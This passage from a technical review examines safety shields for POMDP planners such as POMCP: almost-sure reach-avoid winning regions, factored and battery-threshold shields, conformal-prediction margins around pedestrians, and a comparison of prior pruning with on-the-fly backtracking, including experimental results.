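Mazzi and colleagues tested most rules on the planner that had produced them, so those results also don't show whether a rule works at other settings. The exception is the test of active rule generation in Mazzi's thesis, where rules from a stronger planner shielded a faster one. In Rocksample, every rule he tried raised the faster planner's average return above that of the unshielded version, including rules learned from only five runs.

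## Shields computed from a model of the environment

A rule template covers only the dangers the expert thought of, and the rules that Mazzi and colleagues fitted all allow some risk. Other shields need no expert rule. The designer supplies a model of the environment and lists the states the agent must never enter, and an algorithm works out which actions could lead to them. Most of the shields in this section allow no risk, so they protect more strictly but can also reduce return more.

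### Reaching the goal without ever entering an unsafe state

Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, computed shields for a kind of requirement called an almost-sure reach-avoid specification. It names two sets of states, REACH and AVOID. A policy π wins from a belief b if

Pr(π ever enters AVOID from b) = 0 and Pr(π eventually enters REACH from b) = 1.

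"Almost surely" means with probability one, which is slightly weaker than certainty. For example, a robot on a slippery floor may have to repeat a move until it slides the right way. It could fail forever, but the probability of that is zero.

Restricting the probabilities to zero and one makes it decidable whether some policy in a POMDP reaches the goal with the required probability, although in the worst case the computing time still grows exponentially with the size of the model. For other thresholds, such as 0.95, the question is undecidable, and even approximating the best probability is undecidable, as Chatterjee, Chmelik and Davies (2015) note in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*.

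Some problems have no winning policy. Tiger has none because the agent can never be certain which door is safe. Reach-avoid shields suit problems in which the agent can become certain about whatever is dangerous. In the version of Rocksample that Junges and colleagues use, for example, the robot can determine a rock's quality with certainty from the next square.

### Why the shield ignores probabilities

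Sheng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot on a 6 × 6 grid, where gᵢⱼ is the square in row i and column j. The robot starts at g₁₁ and must reach a flag at g₆₆. Each move takes it one square with probability 0.8 and two squares with probability 0.2. There are obstacles at g₁₅, g₂₁, g₃₄ and g₆₂.

Suppose the robot has moved east once and its noisy sensor reading is consistent with both g₁₂ and g₁₃. Moving east again would take it from g₁₂ to g₁₃ or g₁₄, or from g₁₃ to g₁₄ or g₁₅. Since g₁₅ is an obstacle, the shield blocks "east". If the robot assigns probability q to being at g₁₃, the chance of a collision is 0.2q. That is 4% for q = 0.2 and 0.02% for q = 0.001, and the shield blocks the move in both cases.

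A short argument shows why q makes no difference. For a fixed policy, the probability of entering AVOID from a belief b is a weighted average over the possible states:

Pr_b(AVOID) = Σₛ b(s) · Pr_s(AVOID).

No term is negative, so the sum is zero only if Pr_s(AVOID) is zero for every state s with b(s) > 0. Likewise, the average probability of reaching the goal is one only if it is one from each of those states. A policy that wins from one belief therefore wins from every belief with the same support. It also wins from every belief whose support is a subset of that support, because ruling out a possible state can't create a new danger.

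A winning region is a set of belief supports from each of which some policy wins. The shield allows an action only if every belief support that could follow it lies in the region, so it is not enough for the next square to be safe. For example, moving south from g₁₂ or g₁₃ leads to g₂₂, g₃₂, g₂₃ or g₃₃. None of these is an obstacle, but the shield allows the move only if the robot can still win afterwards, whatever it observes.

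Updating a belief support doesn't require probabilities either. The algorithm collects every state that could follow the states in the support and keeps those that fit the new observation. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that the same shield therefore works for every environment with the same possible transitions. The grid robot's shield would be the same whether the robot slid with probability 0.01 or 0.5.

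The shield depends on the model listing every transition that can happen. If the robot could slide three squares and the model left this out, the shield would allow moves that end in a collision. Including a transition that never occurs does less harm, because the shield still keeps the agent out of AVOID, although the route to the goal may depend on that transition.

### Finding a winning region with a solver

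The difficulty is the number of belief supports. An obstacle grid with 37 states has about a billion of them. Junges and colleagues avoid examining them one by one by asking a solver for simple winning policies and combining the answers. They build on the method of Chatterjee and colleagues, which uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Junges and colleagues add numerical ranks, so they use an SMT solver, the kind of program that also fits the thresholds of rule templates. The algorithm works as follows:

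1. It creates a variable for each pair of an observation and an action, which is true if the policy may take that action after that observation. Another variable for each state records whether the policy can reach it.
2. It requires at least one action for every observation. No reachable state may be in AVOID, and every successor of a reachable state under a chosen action must count as reachable too.
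3. It gives each state a rank. From every reachable state outside REACH, some chosen action must have a possible successor of lower rank, so a path to the goal always exists.
4. The solver looks for values that satisfy all this. If it finds them, they describe a winning policy, and the algorithm adds the belief supports from which that policy wins to the region.
5. The algorithm then adds a shortcut, which lets later policies switch to the one it has just found. It returns to the solver and stops when no new belief support turns up.

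A small maze shows why the shortcuts help. Three corridors lead south from a long passage. The middle one ends at the goal, and the other two end in traps. Halfway down, all three look alike. An agent that might be in either of the outer corridors has to go north, but an agent in the middle one has to go south. A policy that depends only on the current observation can't do both. But such a policy can win from the two ends of the passage, and the algorithm finds it first. In the next round, the solver finds a policy that takes the agent north out of the outer corridors and then switches to the known one.

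Junges and colleagues compared this method with a standard model checker, a program that analyses the model of all belief supports directly. Each run had 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. These are five of their twelve test cases:

| Problem | States | Belief supports | Winning supports found | Solver method | Model checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1.1 · 10⁹ | 4.1 · 10⁷ | 2 s | 6 s |
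| Obstacle, 8 × 8 | 65 | 2.9 · 10¹⁷ | 3.8 · 10¹⁴ | 30 s | out of memory |
| Refuel, 6 × 6 | 270 | 5.6 · 10¹⁴ | 1.2 · 10¹¹ | 6 s | 219 s |
| Evade, 6 × 6 | 4,232 | 1.1 · 10⁸ | 1.0 · 10⁸ | 142 s | out of time |
| Avoid, 7 × 7 | 13,021 | 2.9 · 10¹⁷ | 2.9 · 10¹⁷ | 745 s | out of time |

The method can miss winning supports that need a more complicated policy. Junges and colleagues report that its regions matched the largest possible ones in their tests, but the model checker finished only three of the twelve cases, so this comparison doesn't cover the other nine.

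A region with gaps is just as safe, but it makes the shield stricter than necessary. On the 8 × 8 obstacle grid, the solver needed less than a second to find a policy that wins from the start. The region at that point had about 4.5 billion supports, roughly one for every 84,000 in the final region. A planner restricted to the smaller region would lose many safe actions, possibly including those with the highest return.

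### What a winning region guarantees for POMCP

An agent that obeys the shield never enters AVOID, but it may never reach the goal either. For example, a robot can obey the shield while walking back and forth between two safe squares forever. Junges and colleagues' proof that the agent reaches the goal therefore covers only fair policies. A fair policy takes every allowed action infinitely often at any belief support it visits infinitely often, as an agent that sometimes acts at random does. The region must also be productive, meaning that every support in it has a path to the goal inside the region.

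POMCP chooses the action with the highest estimated value, so it isn't guaranteed to be fair. It relies on the reward to guide it to the goal. Sheng and colleagues write that any agent that stays inside a productive region satisfies the whole specification, but they omit the fairness condition.

Sheng and colleagues' shield also uses POMCP's particles instead of the exact belief support. If 10,000 particles are drawn independently, a state with probability 1 in 10,000 gets no particles about 37% of the time, and the shield then treats that state as impossible. Sampling can also miss a successor state. If ten particles are at g₁₃ and the simulator moves each of them east once, there is a 0.8¹⁰ chance, or about 11%, that none slides into the obstacle. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the particles may miss unsafe states, and they rely on using a sufficiently large number of particles.

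In the experiments, the shielded planners never entered an unsafe state, while unshielded POMCP averaged between 0.5 and 192 such entries per run. Each average covers only ten runs. A planner that failed in 5% of its runs would still complete ten without a failure about 60% of the time, so the results fit the theory, but ten runs are too few to test it closely.

### Splitting the map into smaller models

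Sheng and colleagues gave the solver an hour to compute each winning region. This was not enough for the larger problems, including a refuelling problem with only 1,081 states. They therefore developed factored shields, which divide the model into parts and compute a region for each.

The 6 × 6 grid has four rooms of nine squares. The model of room I, in the north-west corner, contains its own squares and the four outside squares that a single move can reach (g₁₄, g₁₅, g₄₁ and g₅₁). A run in this smaller model stops when the robot leaves the room. The computation starts at the flag:

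1. The algorithm computes a winning region for room IV, which contains the flag.
2. It looks at the neighbouring rooms, II and III. From room II, the robot can enter room IV at g₄₆ or g₅₆, and both are in room IV's region, so they become the goal squares of room II.
3. It computes a winning region for room II with those goals, does the same for room III, and moves on to room I.
4. Whenever a room gains new goal squares, the algorithm recomputes its region and checks its neighbours again. It stops when nothing changes.

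The shield then uses all four regions together. Dividing the map this way scaled much better than treating it as a whole. Factored shields worked for every problem that Sheng and colleagues tried, including a Rocksample model with 1.2 million states and 18 million transitions. They used knowledge of each problem to divide its model and left a general method for dividing models to future work.

Some safe beliefs are lost in the process. Sheng and colleagues give an example on a second map, with obstacles at g₁₆ and g₂₄. If the robot is at g₁₄, just inside room II, moving east risks sliding into g₁₆, and moving south will probably hit g₂₄. But it can go west into room I and then east again. From g₁₃, an eastward move slides over g₁₄ to g₁₅ with probability 0.2, and from g₁₅ the robot can reach the flag safely. If it lands on g₁₄ instead, it can go back and try again. It succeeds with probability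 one, after about 11 moves on average if it always knows its position.

The factored algorithm can't find this policy because the policy crosses the boundary between rooms repeatedly. The algorithm could add the square g₁₄ if g₁₂ and g₁₃ were already in room I's region. But it could add g₁₃ only if g₁₄ already counted as safe, because an eastward move usually ends there. It can't add either square first, so the factored shield blocks every move that might end at g₁₄.

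### A minimum battery level for each action

In the battery problem of Mazzi and colleagues, the expert wrote the recharging rule and the solver fitted its threshold to past runs. Ajdarów and colleagues compute such thresholds from the model. Their agent knows its battery level but may be unsure of its position. Each action uses a whole number of units of energy, and some states, such as charging stations, refill the battery completely. The agent must never run out and must reach the goal with probability one.

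For each belief support B and action a, the shield stores the lowest battery level τ(B, a) at which the action is safe. It allows the action if the current level is at least τ(B, a). Keeping the battery level out of the states makes the model much smaller, since each state would otherwise need a copy for every level.

The algorithm sets the threshold to the worst-case total of the units the action uses and the units the agent will need afterwards. Suppose a robot is in one of two aisles that look alike, and moving east uses one unit. Afterwards, it needs three more units if it was in the first aisle and five if it was in the second, so the threshold is six. If the robot has five units left, the shield blocks the move even when the robot is 99% likely to be in the first aisle. At a charging station, the threshold is zero as long as a full battery is enough for what the robot needs afterwards.

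Taking partial observability into account is harder. Ajdarów and colleagues start from a fast algorithm for agents that can see the state, and apply it by pairing each belief support with a guess at the true state. In this enlarged model the agent can read the guess, which the real agent cannot do. In one of their examples, the agent must choose between two actions without knowing which of two states it is in. One choice leads to a charging station on the way to the goal and the other to a station with no way out. An agent that could read the guess would always choose correctly, so the fast algorithm finds a safe policy even though the real agent has none.

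Ajdarów and colleagues correct this by finding charging stations from which, under some guess, the agent has no chance of safely reaching the goal. For every guess with the same belief support, they stop counting that station as a place to recharge. They then recompute the thresholds and repeat the process until nothing changes.

They prove that the result is an exact shield, which has three properties:

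- An agent that obeys the shield never runs out of power.
- It never enters a trap, which is a belief support and battery level from which no safe policy reaches the goal with probability one.
- Every policy that is safe and reaches the goal with probability one obeys the shield.

Because the shield never removes a policy that meets the requirements, even a perfect planner loses no more return than the requirements themselves make unavoidable. The loss has no such limit with a factored shield or an incomplete winning region. The time needed to compute an exact shield can grow exponentially with the number of states.

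### What resource shields did to survival and cost

Ajdarów and colleagues combined the exact shield with POMCP in FiPOMDP. It applies the shield to the action it executes and to simulated actions, including those in rollouts. As the number of simulations grows, the probability that it picks an optimal safe action, judged by cost over a fixed number of steps, approaches one.

The experiments compared FiPOMDP with unshielded POMCP on a Tiger problem with a battery, on underwater vehicles drifting in a grid, and on an electric car crossing part of Manhattan. The results are costs, so lower is better, and reaching the goal in the last two problems counted as −1,000. Each result is an average over 100 runs, or 1,000 for Tiger. The table lists POMCP first and FiPOMDP second.

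| Problem | Runs without power failure | Runs reaching the goal | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, roars 85% reliable | 99.9% / 100% | 99.4% / 99.5% | 312 / 311 |
| Tiger, roars 60% reliable | 86.8% / 100% | 48.5% / 57.3% | 915 / 1,020 |
| Underwater, 8 × 8 | 61% / 100% | 60% / 98% | −556 / −970 |
| Underwater, 12 × 12 | 8% / 100% | 7% / 92% | 24 / −898 |
| Underwater, 16 × 16 | 4% / 100% | 3% / 87% | 68 / −839 |
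| Underwater, 20 × 20 | 6% / 100% | 5% / 87% | 46 / −839 |
| Manhattan | 99% / 100% | 56% / 50% | 2,353 / 2,745 |

The gains for the underwater vehicle are far too large to be chance. Without a shield, it usually ran out of power and lost the reward for reaching the goal, so the shield improved both safety and return. But the baseline is weak, because ordinary POMCP does not consider the battery level, and running out of power reduced its return no more than failing to reach the goal did. In a preprint of the paper, Ajdarów and colleagues announced a comparison with a larger penalty for running out, but the results table in the published version does not include it.

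In Manhattan, the shielded car had a higher cost and reached the goal less often. Ajdarów and colleagues explain that the shield forbids a fast route that the unshielded car takes at a small risk of running out of battery. This is plausible, but both differences are only about one standard error, so a hundred runs are too few to tell whether the shield made the car slower.

The second Tiger problem had a higher average cost with the shield, even though more runs reached the goal. In Tiger, opening either door counts as reaching the goal. Meeting the tiger adds 5,000 to the cost and finding the treasure subtracts 500, so opening a door raises the cost on average unless the agent is at least 91% sure the treasure is behind it. The published averages and standard deviations imply that about three in ten openings met the tiger. The shield kept the battery charged, which gave the agent more chances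 to open the wrong door. The difference in average cost is about 1.2 standard errors, which is also small enough to be chance.

The same calculation for the first Tiger problem implies that about one run in seven ended with the tiger, with or without the shield. The shield protected the battery and had no rule about the tiger, so a report of 100% survival covers only the danger in the shield's specification.

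Computing the shield took less than a second for Tiger, 65 seconds for Manhattan's 22,434 states and 494 seconds for the largest underwater grid. FiPOMDP also took longer per decision on the underwater grids, for example 3.2 seconds instead of 1.9 on the smallest.

### Obstacles that move

A region computed in advance is no help when the obstacles are pedestrians who may walk anywhere, so Sheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) compute a new one at every step in *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*. The robot's own position is uncertain, but it observes the pedestrians' positions exactly. A neural network predicts each pedestrian's next three positions from their past movements.

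Such a network's predictions come with no estimate of their error. Conformal prediction adds one by using the network's past errors to set a margin around its next prediction. For example, if the last 30 errors and the next one all come from the same source, the probability that the next one exceeds all the others is at most 1 in 31. The method assumes no particular error distribution.

Pedestrians may change their behaviour, so old errors may not be typical of new ones. Adaptive conformal prediction corrects for this as it goes. The margin is the ⌈(K + 1)(1 − λ)⌉-th smallest of the last K errors, and after each step λ changes by

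λ ← λ + α(δ − miss),

where δ is the target failure rate, α is a small learning rate, and "miss" is 1 if the last error exceeded its margin and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers λ, which tends to widen the next margins.

The experiments used δ = 0.05 and α = 0.0008. With K = 30 and λ = 0.0495, as in Sheng and colleagues' worked example, the margin is the largest of the last 30 errors. λ changes very slowly at these settings. One miss lowers it by 0.00076, and it would take more than 20 misses to change which error sets the margin.

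At each step, the planner goes through this procedure:

1. It predicts the pedestrians' positions one, two and three steps ahead and calculates a margin for each.
2. It marks a robot position as unsafe if its distance from a predicted pedestrian is less than the margin plus a fixed safety buffer.
3. It lists the belief supports the robot could reach within three steps. At the third step, every support without an unsafe position is winning.
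4. It works backwards. An earlier support is winning if it contains no unsafe position and some action leads only to winning supports at the next step.
5. POMCP searches with this shield on the first three actions of every simulation. Later actions have no shield, because there are no predictions for them.

Sheng and colleagues' example uses a buffer of 2. In one simulation, the robot moves to (18, 5), and its next candidate action is to slide north to (18, 7). The pedestrian's predicted position two steps ahead is (17.947, 9.743), about 2.74 away. This is outside the buffer, so a shield that used the prediction without a margin would allow the move. Their shield adds a margin of 1.329 for two-step predictions, which raises the required distance to 3.329, so it blocks the move.

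### The guarantee among pedestrians

Sheng and colleagues prove that the long-run average probability of keeping the required distance is at least 1 − δ, or 95% here. Because this bound applies to the average over an endless run, violations can still occur in up to 5% of steps, and the probability at any particular step can be below 95%.

The proof gives a lower bound of 1 − δ − (λ₀ + α)/(Tα) for a run of T steps, where λ₀ is the starting value of λ. If λ₀ is 0.05, the last term is 63.5/T, so the bound is below zero for runs of up to 66 steps and reaches 90% at 1,270 steps. The bound therefore guarantees little or nothing for short runs, although the shield may still work well on them.

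The proof also requires accurate particles and a safe action at every step. A robot may enter a position that was winning under the last predictions, then have no safe action once the pedestrians have moved and the predictions are updated.

In the experiments, pedestrians followed recorded paths from three real scenes, and the buffer was half a grid square. Sheng and colleagues compared POMCP without a shield, a shield that trusted the predictions exactly, and the shield with conformal margins. These are the averages over 100 runs with the most pedestrians in each scene:

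| Scene | Pedestrians | Time at a safe distance: no shield / no margins / margins | Travel time in seconds: no shield / margins | Closest approach with margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 65 | 87.2% / 94.3% / 96.7% | 21.2 / 22.6 | 0.42 |
| Hotel | 55 | 92.1% / 95.7% / 98.2% | 20.2 / 20.3 | 0.60 |
| GC | 200 | 89.5% / 93.1% / 95.1% | 39.6 / 74.3 | 0.25 |

The shield with margins met the 95% target in all nine settings, while the shield without margins missed it in five. The target still allows violations. Most runs in the GC scene probably included at least one, since the closest approach averaged 0.25 squares, half the required distance.

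Sheng and colleagues do not report returns, so the nearest substitute is travel time. It hardly changed in the two less crowded scenes but almost doubled in GC, the most crowded one, where the robot had to make long detours or wait. The shield added 0.07 seconds to an average planning time of 0.28 seconds per step.

### Agents that learn behind a shield

Carr and colleagues gave precomputed reach-avoid shields to agents that learn by trial and error instead of searching with a model. A shield helps these agents in a way that it does not help a planner with a complete simulator, because without a shield they have to fail to find out what is dangerous. The experiments used six grid problems, most of them also used by Junges and colleagues. The table shows the violations of REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm, averaged over the six problems. Learning lasted 5,000 episodes, and each episode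 could have at most one violation.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

The shields also helped agents learn faster and often raised their final reward. Carr and colleagues attribute this to the agents seeing the goal more often. In their obstacle problem, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it could not crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps. POMCP's rollouts are often random too, so shielding them could improve its value estimates for the same reason.

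When Carr and colleagues gradually removed the shield, the agent kept most of what it had learned, and its reward stayed close to the shielded agent's. Gradual removal could be useful when a shield is stricter than the danger justifies, but it gives up the shield's guarantee, and some violations still occurred.

The shield made little difference to reward in Evade, where the agent has to reach an exit without meeting a faster robot. About nine in ten belief supports in Evade are winning, so the shield often blocks nothing. When it does block an action, another is often just as good, and the collisions it prevents were unlikely. The shield also doesn't lead the agent to the exit. An agent acting at random reached the exit in about 1% of episodes without the shield and in only 8% with it.

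## Checking only the next action or every simulated action

A winning region determines which actions an agent may execute, but POMCP simulates far more actions than it executes. In the experiments below, it runs 40,000 simulations of up to 200 actions each for every decision. A shield can check only the action the agent is about to execute, as the rule-based shields do, or it can check the simulated actions too. Sheng and colleagues built both versions as an extension of PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, and compared them on the same maps.

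### The same region applied at two points

With prior pruning, the shield acts before the search begins. At each real step:

1. For every action, the planner runs the simulator once from each particle in the current belief.
2. It groups the resulting states by the observation that came with them. Each group approximates a belief support that could follow the action.
3. If any group lies outside the winning region, the planner removes the action.
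4. POMCP then searches as usual. Every simulation starts with one of the remaining actions, and nothing restricts the actions after that.

With on-the-fly backtracking, the check takes place inside the search:

1. POMCP starts with all actions available.
2. Whenever a simulation takes action a after history h, the simulator returns a next state and an observation o.
3. The planner adds that state to the particles stored for the history hao and checks whether the enlarged set is still in the winning region.
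4. If it is not, the planner cuts the branch for a at h, and later simulations can't take a there.
5. When the search ends, the agent executes the surviving action with the highest value at the root.

In the slippery grid example, the robot may be at g₁₂ or g₁₃, and there is an obstacle at g₁₅. Prior pruning simulates "east" from every particle, finds that one result is g₁₅, and removes the action. Backtracking removes it once the robot slides from g₁₃ to g₁₅ in a simulation. If half the particles are at g₁₃, this happens in one of ten eastward simulations, so the search wastes little time on the move.

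If the winning region is complete, cutting a branch at the first failed check is never too early. Any support with a losing subset is itself losing, so adding particles to a set that fails cannot make it pass. However, a set with few particles can pass and then fail once it gains more. At a history that the search has never visited, the set contains only the one simulated state. The check then tests whether the agent could win if it knew its state exactly, which is easier than winning while unsure of it. Backtracking is therefore least strict deep in the tree and in rollouts.

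### A shortcut the shield will block later

Prior pruning keeps every executed action inside the winning region, but it can mislead the planner about what its actions are worth. Suppose a robot at a fork can go left or right. Going right is worth 80. Going left leads to a second fork, with a shortcut worth 100 and a detour worth 40. The shortcut carries a small risk, so the shield will forbid it when the robot gets there. (These numbers are invented and leave out discounting.)

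| | Estimated value of left | Estimated value of right | Choice | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior pruning | 100 | 80 | left | 40 |
| Backtracking | 40 | 80 | right | 80 |

Prior pruning allows the robot to go left, which is safe because the detour is always available. The simulations then take the shortcut, which makes left look like the better choice. One step later, the shield blocks the shortcut and the robot has to take the detour.

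More simulations would not help. Write V*(b) for the best expected return from belief b without a shield and V*σ(b) for the best return with one. Given enough simulations, prior pruning picks the legal action with the highest value of

R(b, a) + γ · E[V*(b′)],

where b′ is the next belief. It should use V*σ(b′), because the shield will still be on at the next step. In the example, V* after going left is 100 and V*σ is 40, so a million simulations would only make the planner more certain of the wrong answer.

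The mistake can also repeat forever. Suppose there is no detour, but the robot can walk back to the first fork, and it loses 1 point for each move between the forks. Going left looks worth 99. The robot goes left, finds the shortcut blocked, walks back and faces the same choice again. It loses 2 points each time and never reaches the goal. With backtracking, the best plan that starts with left is to return and go right, which is worth 78, so the robot goes right at once.

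An overestimate does no harm unless it changes the ranking of the actions. *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs (Technical Report)* (Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues, 2016) gives an example where it would not change the ranking. Its algorithm, G-POMCP, is a version of POMCP that guarantees a minimum payoff in every run and checks both real and simulated actions. In the example, a robot mines one of two types of ore, and type 1 has probability 0.9. The reward for success is 100, halved for each step taken. A tool made for one type always works on that type but ruins everything if used on the other. A safe tool works with probability 0.6 and can be tried again, and a sensor identifies the type but takes a step to use.

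Using the type 1 tool immediately has the highest expected payoff, 45, but can end with nothing. If every run must have a payoff of at least 5, the best policy tries the safe tool twice and then uses the sensor, for an expected payoff of 37. Prior pruning would estimate the value of using the safe tool first at 39, because its simulations switch to the forbidden type 1 tool afterwards. The robot still picks the safe tool, because the only other legal action, using the sensor, is worth 25. The same happens at the second step, and at the third only the sensor is legal, so prior pruning ends up with the best policy.

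The two methods also agree when the best unshielded policy never breaks the shield's rules, because V* and V*σ are then equal at every belief that policy reaches. A large penalty for unsafe events makes this more likely, because it lowers the shortcut's return in the planner's simulations. This may be why Mazzi and colleagues still saw return rise when checking only the next action, since they set the penalty at 100 in most of their problems.

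### What the two methods did to return

Sheng and colleagues tested both methods on their obstacle and refuelling problems and on a version of rocksample in which the robot must not collect a dangerous rock. In the refuelling problem, E is the battery's capacity. They combined each method with centralised shields, which use one winning region for the whole model, and with factored shields. Each result is an average over 10 runs. Their model has no discount factor, so the returns are plain sums of rewards.

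| Problem | Unsafe states per run, no shield | Return, no shield | Centralised: prior pruning / backtracking | Factored: prior pruning / backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 1.0 | 978.9 | 929.9 / 968.1 | 921.7 / 968.7 |
| Obstacle, 8 × 8 | 2.0 | 972.0 | 977.1 / 980.1 | 962.9 / 979.8 |
| Obstacle, 9 × 9 | 1.9 | 974.0 | 944.0 / 962.0 | 939.3 / 964.0 |
| Refuel, 6 × 6, E = 8 | 20.4 | 861.4 | 795.9 / 939.9 | 912.8 / 917.8 |
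| Refuel, 9 × 9, E = 6 | 40.0 | 741.9 | −261.6 / 904.5 | −259.6 / 760.8 |
| Refuel, 12 × 12, E = 8 | 192.1 | −199.0 | timed out | −248.4 / 933.6 |
| Rocksample, 6 × 6, 3 rocks | 0.7 | 1,001.1 | 492.6 / 1,020.9 | 840.6 / 1,062.3 |
| Rocksample, 8 × 8, 4 rocks | 0.5 | 1,013.3 | timed out | 406.6 / 1,091.5 |
| Rocksample, 9 × 9, 6 rocks | 1.9 | 1,008.0 | timed out | −119.0 / 540.4 |

No shielded run entered an unsafe state. Compared with the unshielded planner, prior pruning lowered return on 5 of 6 problems with a centralised shield and on 8 of 9 with a factored one. Backtracking raised return on 4 of 6 problems with the centralised shield and on 6 of 9 with the factored one. The centralised counts leave out three problems on which the solver ran out of time.

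The two methods differed most on the 9 × 9 refuelling map. With a centralised shield, prior pruning lowered the return from 741.9 to −261.6, whereas backtracking raised it to 904.5. Both used the same winning region, so the difference must come from where each method checks actions.

Sheng and colleagues conclude that backtracking "generally" gives a higher return than prior pruning, and it does so in all 15 comparisons in their table. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of backtracking winning on all nine maps with factored shields would be 1 in 512.

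### How far ten runs can be trusted

Sheng and colleagues report no error bars, but how much one run affects the averages can be estimated from the refuelling results. On the 12 × 12 map, the unshielded robot spent an average of 192.1 steps per run in unsafe states and had a return of −199.0. These figures are consistent with a limit of about 200 steps per run, with the robot running out of power early in all ten runs and then losing 1 point per step for standing still.

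The same explanation fits the other two maps. If one robot in ten was stranded on the 6 × 6 map and two in ten on the 9 × 9 map, the remaining robots averaged about 979 and 977 respectively, which are plausible returns for reaching the goal. One stranded robot would therefore lower the average for ten robots by about 118 points.

That makes some of the differences in the table look small. On the 9 × 9 map, backtracking with a centralised shield gained 163 points, mostly by saving two robots. If the method made no difference and two of the 20 robots failed, both would be in the unshielded group about 24% of the time. The gain on the 12 × 12 map is much less likely to be due to chance, because all ten unshielded robots apparently failed, while an average of 933.6 means that all or nearly all of the ten shielded robots arrived.

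The collapse under prior pruning is also too large to be chance. An average near −260 suggests that none of the ten robots reached the goal, since a single success would add more than 100 points to the average. Two hundred steps at 1 point each would lose only 200 points, so recharging may have carried a penalty that Sheng and colleagues do not list. These robots never entered an unsafe state, but they probably failed the other half of the specification, which is to reach the goal with probability one. A loop like the one at the fork would explain this. In such a loop, the simulations keep finding a direct route that uses too much power, the shield blocks it when the robot gets close, and the search never favours the longer route past the charging stations.

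### What a collision would have to cost

In the obstacle problem, we can roughly estimate how far each robot travelled from its return, because reaching the goal adds 1,000, each move subtracts 1 and each collision subtracts 5. On the 6 × 6 map, the unshielded robot made about 16 moves and had one collision. The robot with a centralised shield made about 32 moves with backtracking and about 70 with prior pruning. Avoiding every risk of collision therefore took about 16 extra moves, and prior pruning added about 38 more without improving safety.

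A collision loses 5 points, fewer than those 16 moves do, so the shield lowers return even with backtracking. If the unshielded robot's behaviour stayed the same, backtracking would match its return on this map at a collision penalty of about 16 points, and prior pruning would at about 54. On the 9 × 9 map, these break-even penalties are about 11 and 21. At the penalty of 100 that Mazzi and colleagues use, the unshielded returns on the two maps would fall to about 884 and 794, below every shielded return in the same rows. An unshielded planner using the higher penalty in its planning would take fewer risks, so the true break-even penalties are probably somewhat higher.

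Shielding added a modest amount of computing time. On the 9 × 9 obstacle map, a decision took 0.13 seconds without a shield, 0.18 with prior pruning and 0.32 with backtracking and a centralised shield. On the 6 × 6 refuelling map, both methods were faster than the unshielded planner, and Sheng and colleagues attribute this to the pruned branches.

### How much the rollouts matter

Backtracking checks actions in both the search tree and the rollouts, and Sheng and colleagues did not test the two separately. *Monte Carlo Tree Search guided by Symbolic Advice for MDPs* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and Raskin, 2020) treats them separately for an agent that can see the true state. It proves that a search restricted throughout the tree converges to the best value in the pruned model, provided the restriction always leaves an action available. If the restriction also never removes the best action,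 this equals the best value in the original model. The proof allows any rule for the rollouts, so the choice of rule does not change the value the search converges to.

With a limited number of simulations they mattered a great deal. Busatto-Gaston and his co-authors tested the method on Pac-Man, where the player eats food pills while avoiding ghosts. The search ran 100 iterations per move and looked ten moves ahead. One restriction removed moves from the tree that could lead to contact with a ghost within three moves. The other made the search draw its rollouts only from paths without contact. These are the games won out of 100 on the small map:

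| Search | Four ghosts moving at random | One chasing ghost and three random ones |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 17 | 11 |
| Tree restricted | 25 | 16 |
| Rollouts restricted | 71 | 27 |
| Both restricted | 85 | 33 |

The difference from restricting only the tree could be due to chance, while restricting the rollouts raised wins from 17 to 71. The fully restricted search took about three times as long per move, but an unrestricted search given the same time won only 26 games.

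Random rollouts evaluate dangerous positions poorly, because a player who moves at random soon runs into a ghost wherever it starts. Almost every position looks bad, so the results don't show which moves are better. The restricted rollouts underestimate the danger, because they leave out every path on which a ghost catches the player, even when only luck could have prevented it. They were still far more useful than random rollouts in these games.

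Pac-Man favours a shield because, unlike in the obstacle problem, the safe move is usually also the one with the higher expected score. Losing deducts 500 points, while eating a pill adds 10. The results therefore show that checking simulated actions can make a search much more efficient, but they do not show what happens when safety and reward conflict.

Backtracking has its own weakness when simulations are few. The search may take a forbidden action many times before the simulator returns the state that exposes the danger. Cutting the branch stops further visits, but the published procedure doesn't remove the earlier returns from the averages closer to the root. At the fork, if the search takes the shortcut k times before cutting it, the average for left stays above 80 until the search has tried the detour at least k/2 times. This usually corrects itself with 40,000 simulations per decision,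 but may not with a few hundred.

### States that have no particles

The proof that shielded runs are safe assumes that the planner knows which states are possible. Both methods take the possible states from particles, so they can miss a rare state. If a state has probability p, the chance that none of N independent particles contains it is (1 − p)ᴺ, or about e^(−Np). For p = 1 in 10,000 and N = 10,000, this gives the earlier figure of 37%. Reducing that chance to 1% would take about 46,000 particles.

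Prior pruning must also sample the dangerous outcome itself. When the robot moves east from a belief that gives g₁₃ probability q, each particle produces a collision with probability 0.2q:

| Probability of being at g₁₃ | Collision risk of "east" | Chance that 10,000 particles miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | almost none |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 0.002% | 82% |

An exact shield blocks "east" in all three rows. The particle version often allows it in the last row, but the risks it misses are mostly tiny. For a collision risk r, the chance that the particles miss the danger and the collision then happens is r(1 − r)ᴺ. This is at most about 1/(eN), or 3.7 in 100,000 for 10,000 particles. A robot that faced this worst case at 1,000 decisions in a row would have about a 3.6% chance of a collision. That is acceptable for many tasks, but the specification requires a probability of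 zero.

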